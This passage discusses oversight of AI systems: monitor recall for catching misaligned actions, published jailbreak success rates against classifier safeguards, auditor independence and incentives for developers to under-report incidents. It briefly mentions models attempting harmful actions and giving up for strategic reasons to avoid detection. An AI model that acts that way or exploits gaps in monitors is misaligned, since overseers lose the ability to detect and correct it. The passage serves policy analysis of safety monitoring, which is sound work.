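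OpenAI wants monitors with high recall, meaning they catch most misaligned actions. Recall is the detection rate d, so if a minimum were stated, an auditor could estimate the total number of misaligned actions from the number caught. 卜's account mentions no such minimum, and the requirement it describes covers only *known* types of misbehaviour.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi considers the proposal much better than current practice but objects that it doesn't treat every attempt as an incident. He thinks misalignment should count as soon as a model tries to do something harmful, even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up for strategic reasons. Recording attempts would capture near misses, which are common enough to reveal a trend before a failure does harm.

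### Published failure rates

Developers publish some test results for their safeguards. Anthropic reported in 2025 that 4.4% of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts succeeded against a version of its Claude model protected by classifiers, compared with 86% without the classifiers. If the prompts were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 4.0% to 4.8%. Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4 gave margins of error for the share of harmful requests that the model handled safely.

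These margins cover only chance variation within a test set. They don't account for differences between synthetic and real prompts, or for mistakes by the program that grades the answers. The developers' safety policies also don't set a failure-rate threshold to compare the results with.

Outsiders often can't check published figures. In late 2026 OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may surpass human abilities. It also released data on how well its models predict text, offering this as a possible common measure of progress. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the figures come from the company's internal code and nobody outside the company can verify them. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

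### Independent auditors and the incentive to under-report

Buhl and colleagues explain that a safety case usually needs an outside reviewer because the developer writes it. But an auditor that the developer selects and pays may hesitate to fail its client, and a strict auditor may not be hired again. A regulator could instead assign auditors or pay them from a fee that all developers share. Auditors also need the raw test results and logs, since they can't recalculate a miss rate from a summary.

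The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Such evaluators can find problems that no published document would reveal, as METR and Redwood did in their pilot review of OpenAI. OpenAI told them it had since patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. Evaluators who can't return to check a fix have to rely on the company's account of it.

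Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that audits would stop a dangerous release. He expects safety cases for highly capable models to rest on unprincipled judgements, and thinks commercial pressure would lead auditors to approve them. Companies would continue as before, but with the auditors' endorsement. He would rather restrict the use of AI in AI research now while developing a science of risk assessment.

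His objection is stronger for some parts of a safety case than for others. An auditor can check a classifier's miss rate on a test set by rerunning the test, but she can't do the same for the estimated chance that a missed request leads to an attack. The threshold depends just as much on that estimate.

Penalties can also discourage a developer from looking for failures. Suppose two companies each have 20 incidents a year. One detects 18 and reports them all, while the other detects and reports two. A regulator that judges them by their reports will punish the more careful company. Westover similarly warns that a company has a reason to avoid tests in which its models might misbehave if bad results can halt its work.

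A regulator can reduce this incentive by requiring each company to report its detection rate along with its incidents, and by having an auditor measure that rate with planted failures. In this example, the first company would report 18 incidents at a detection rate of 90%, and the second would report two at 10%. The regulator would estimate that each had 20 incidents. It could then reserve its heaviest penalties for concealment, so that a company has more to lose by hiding a failure than by finding one.
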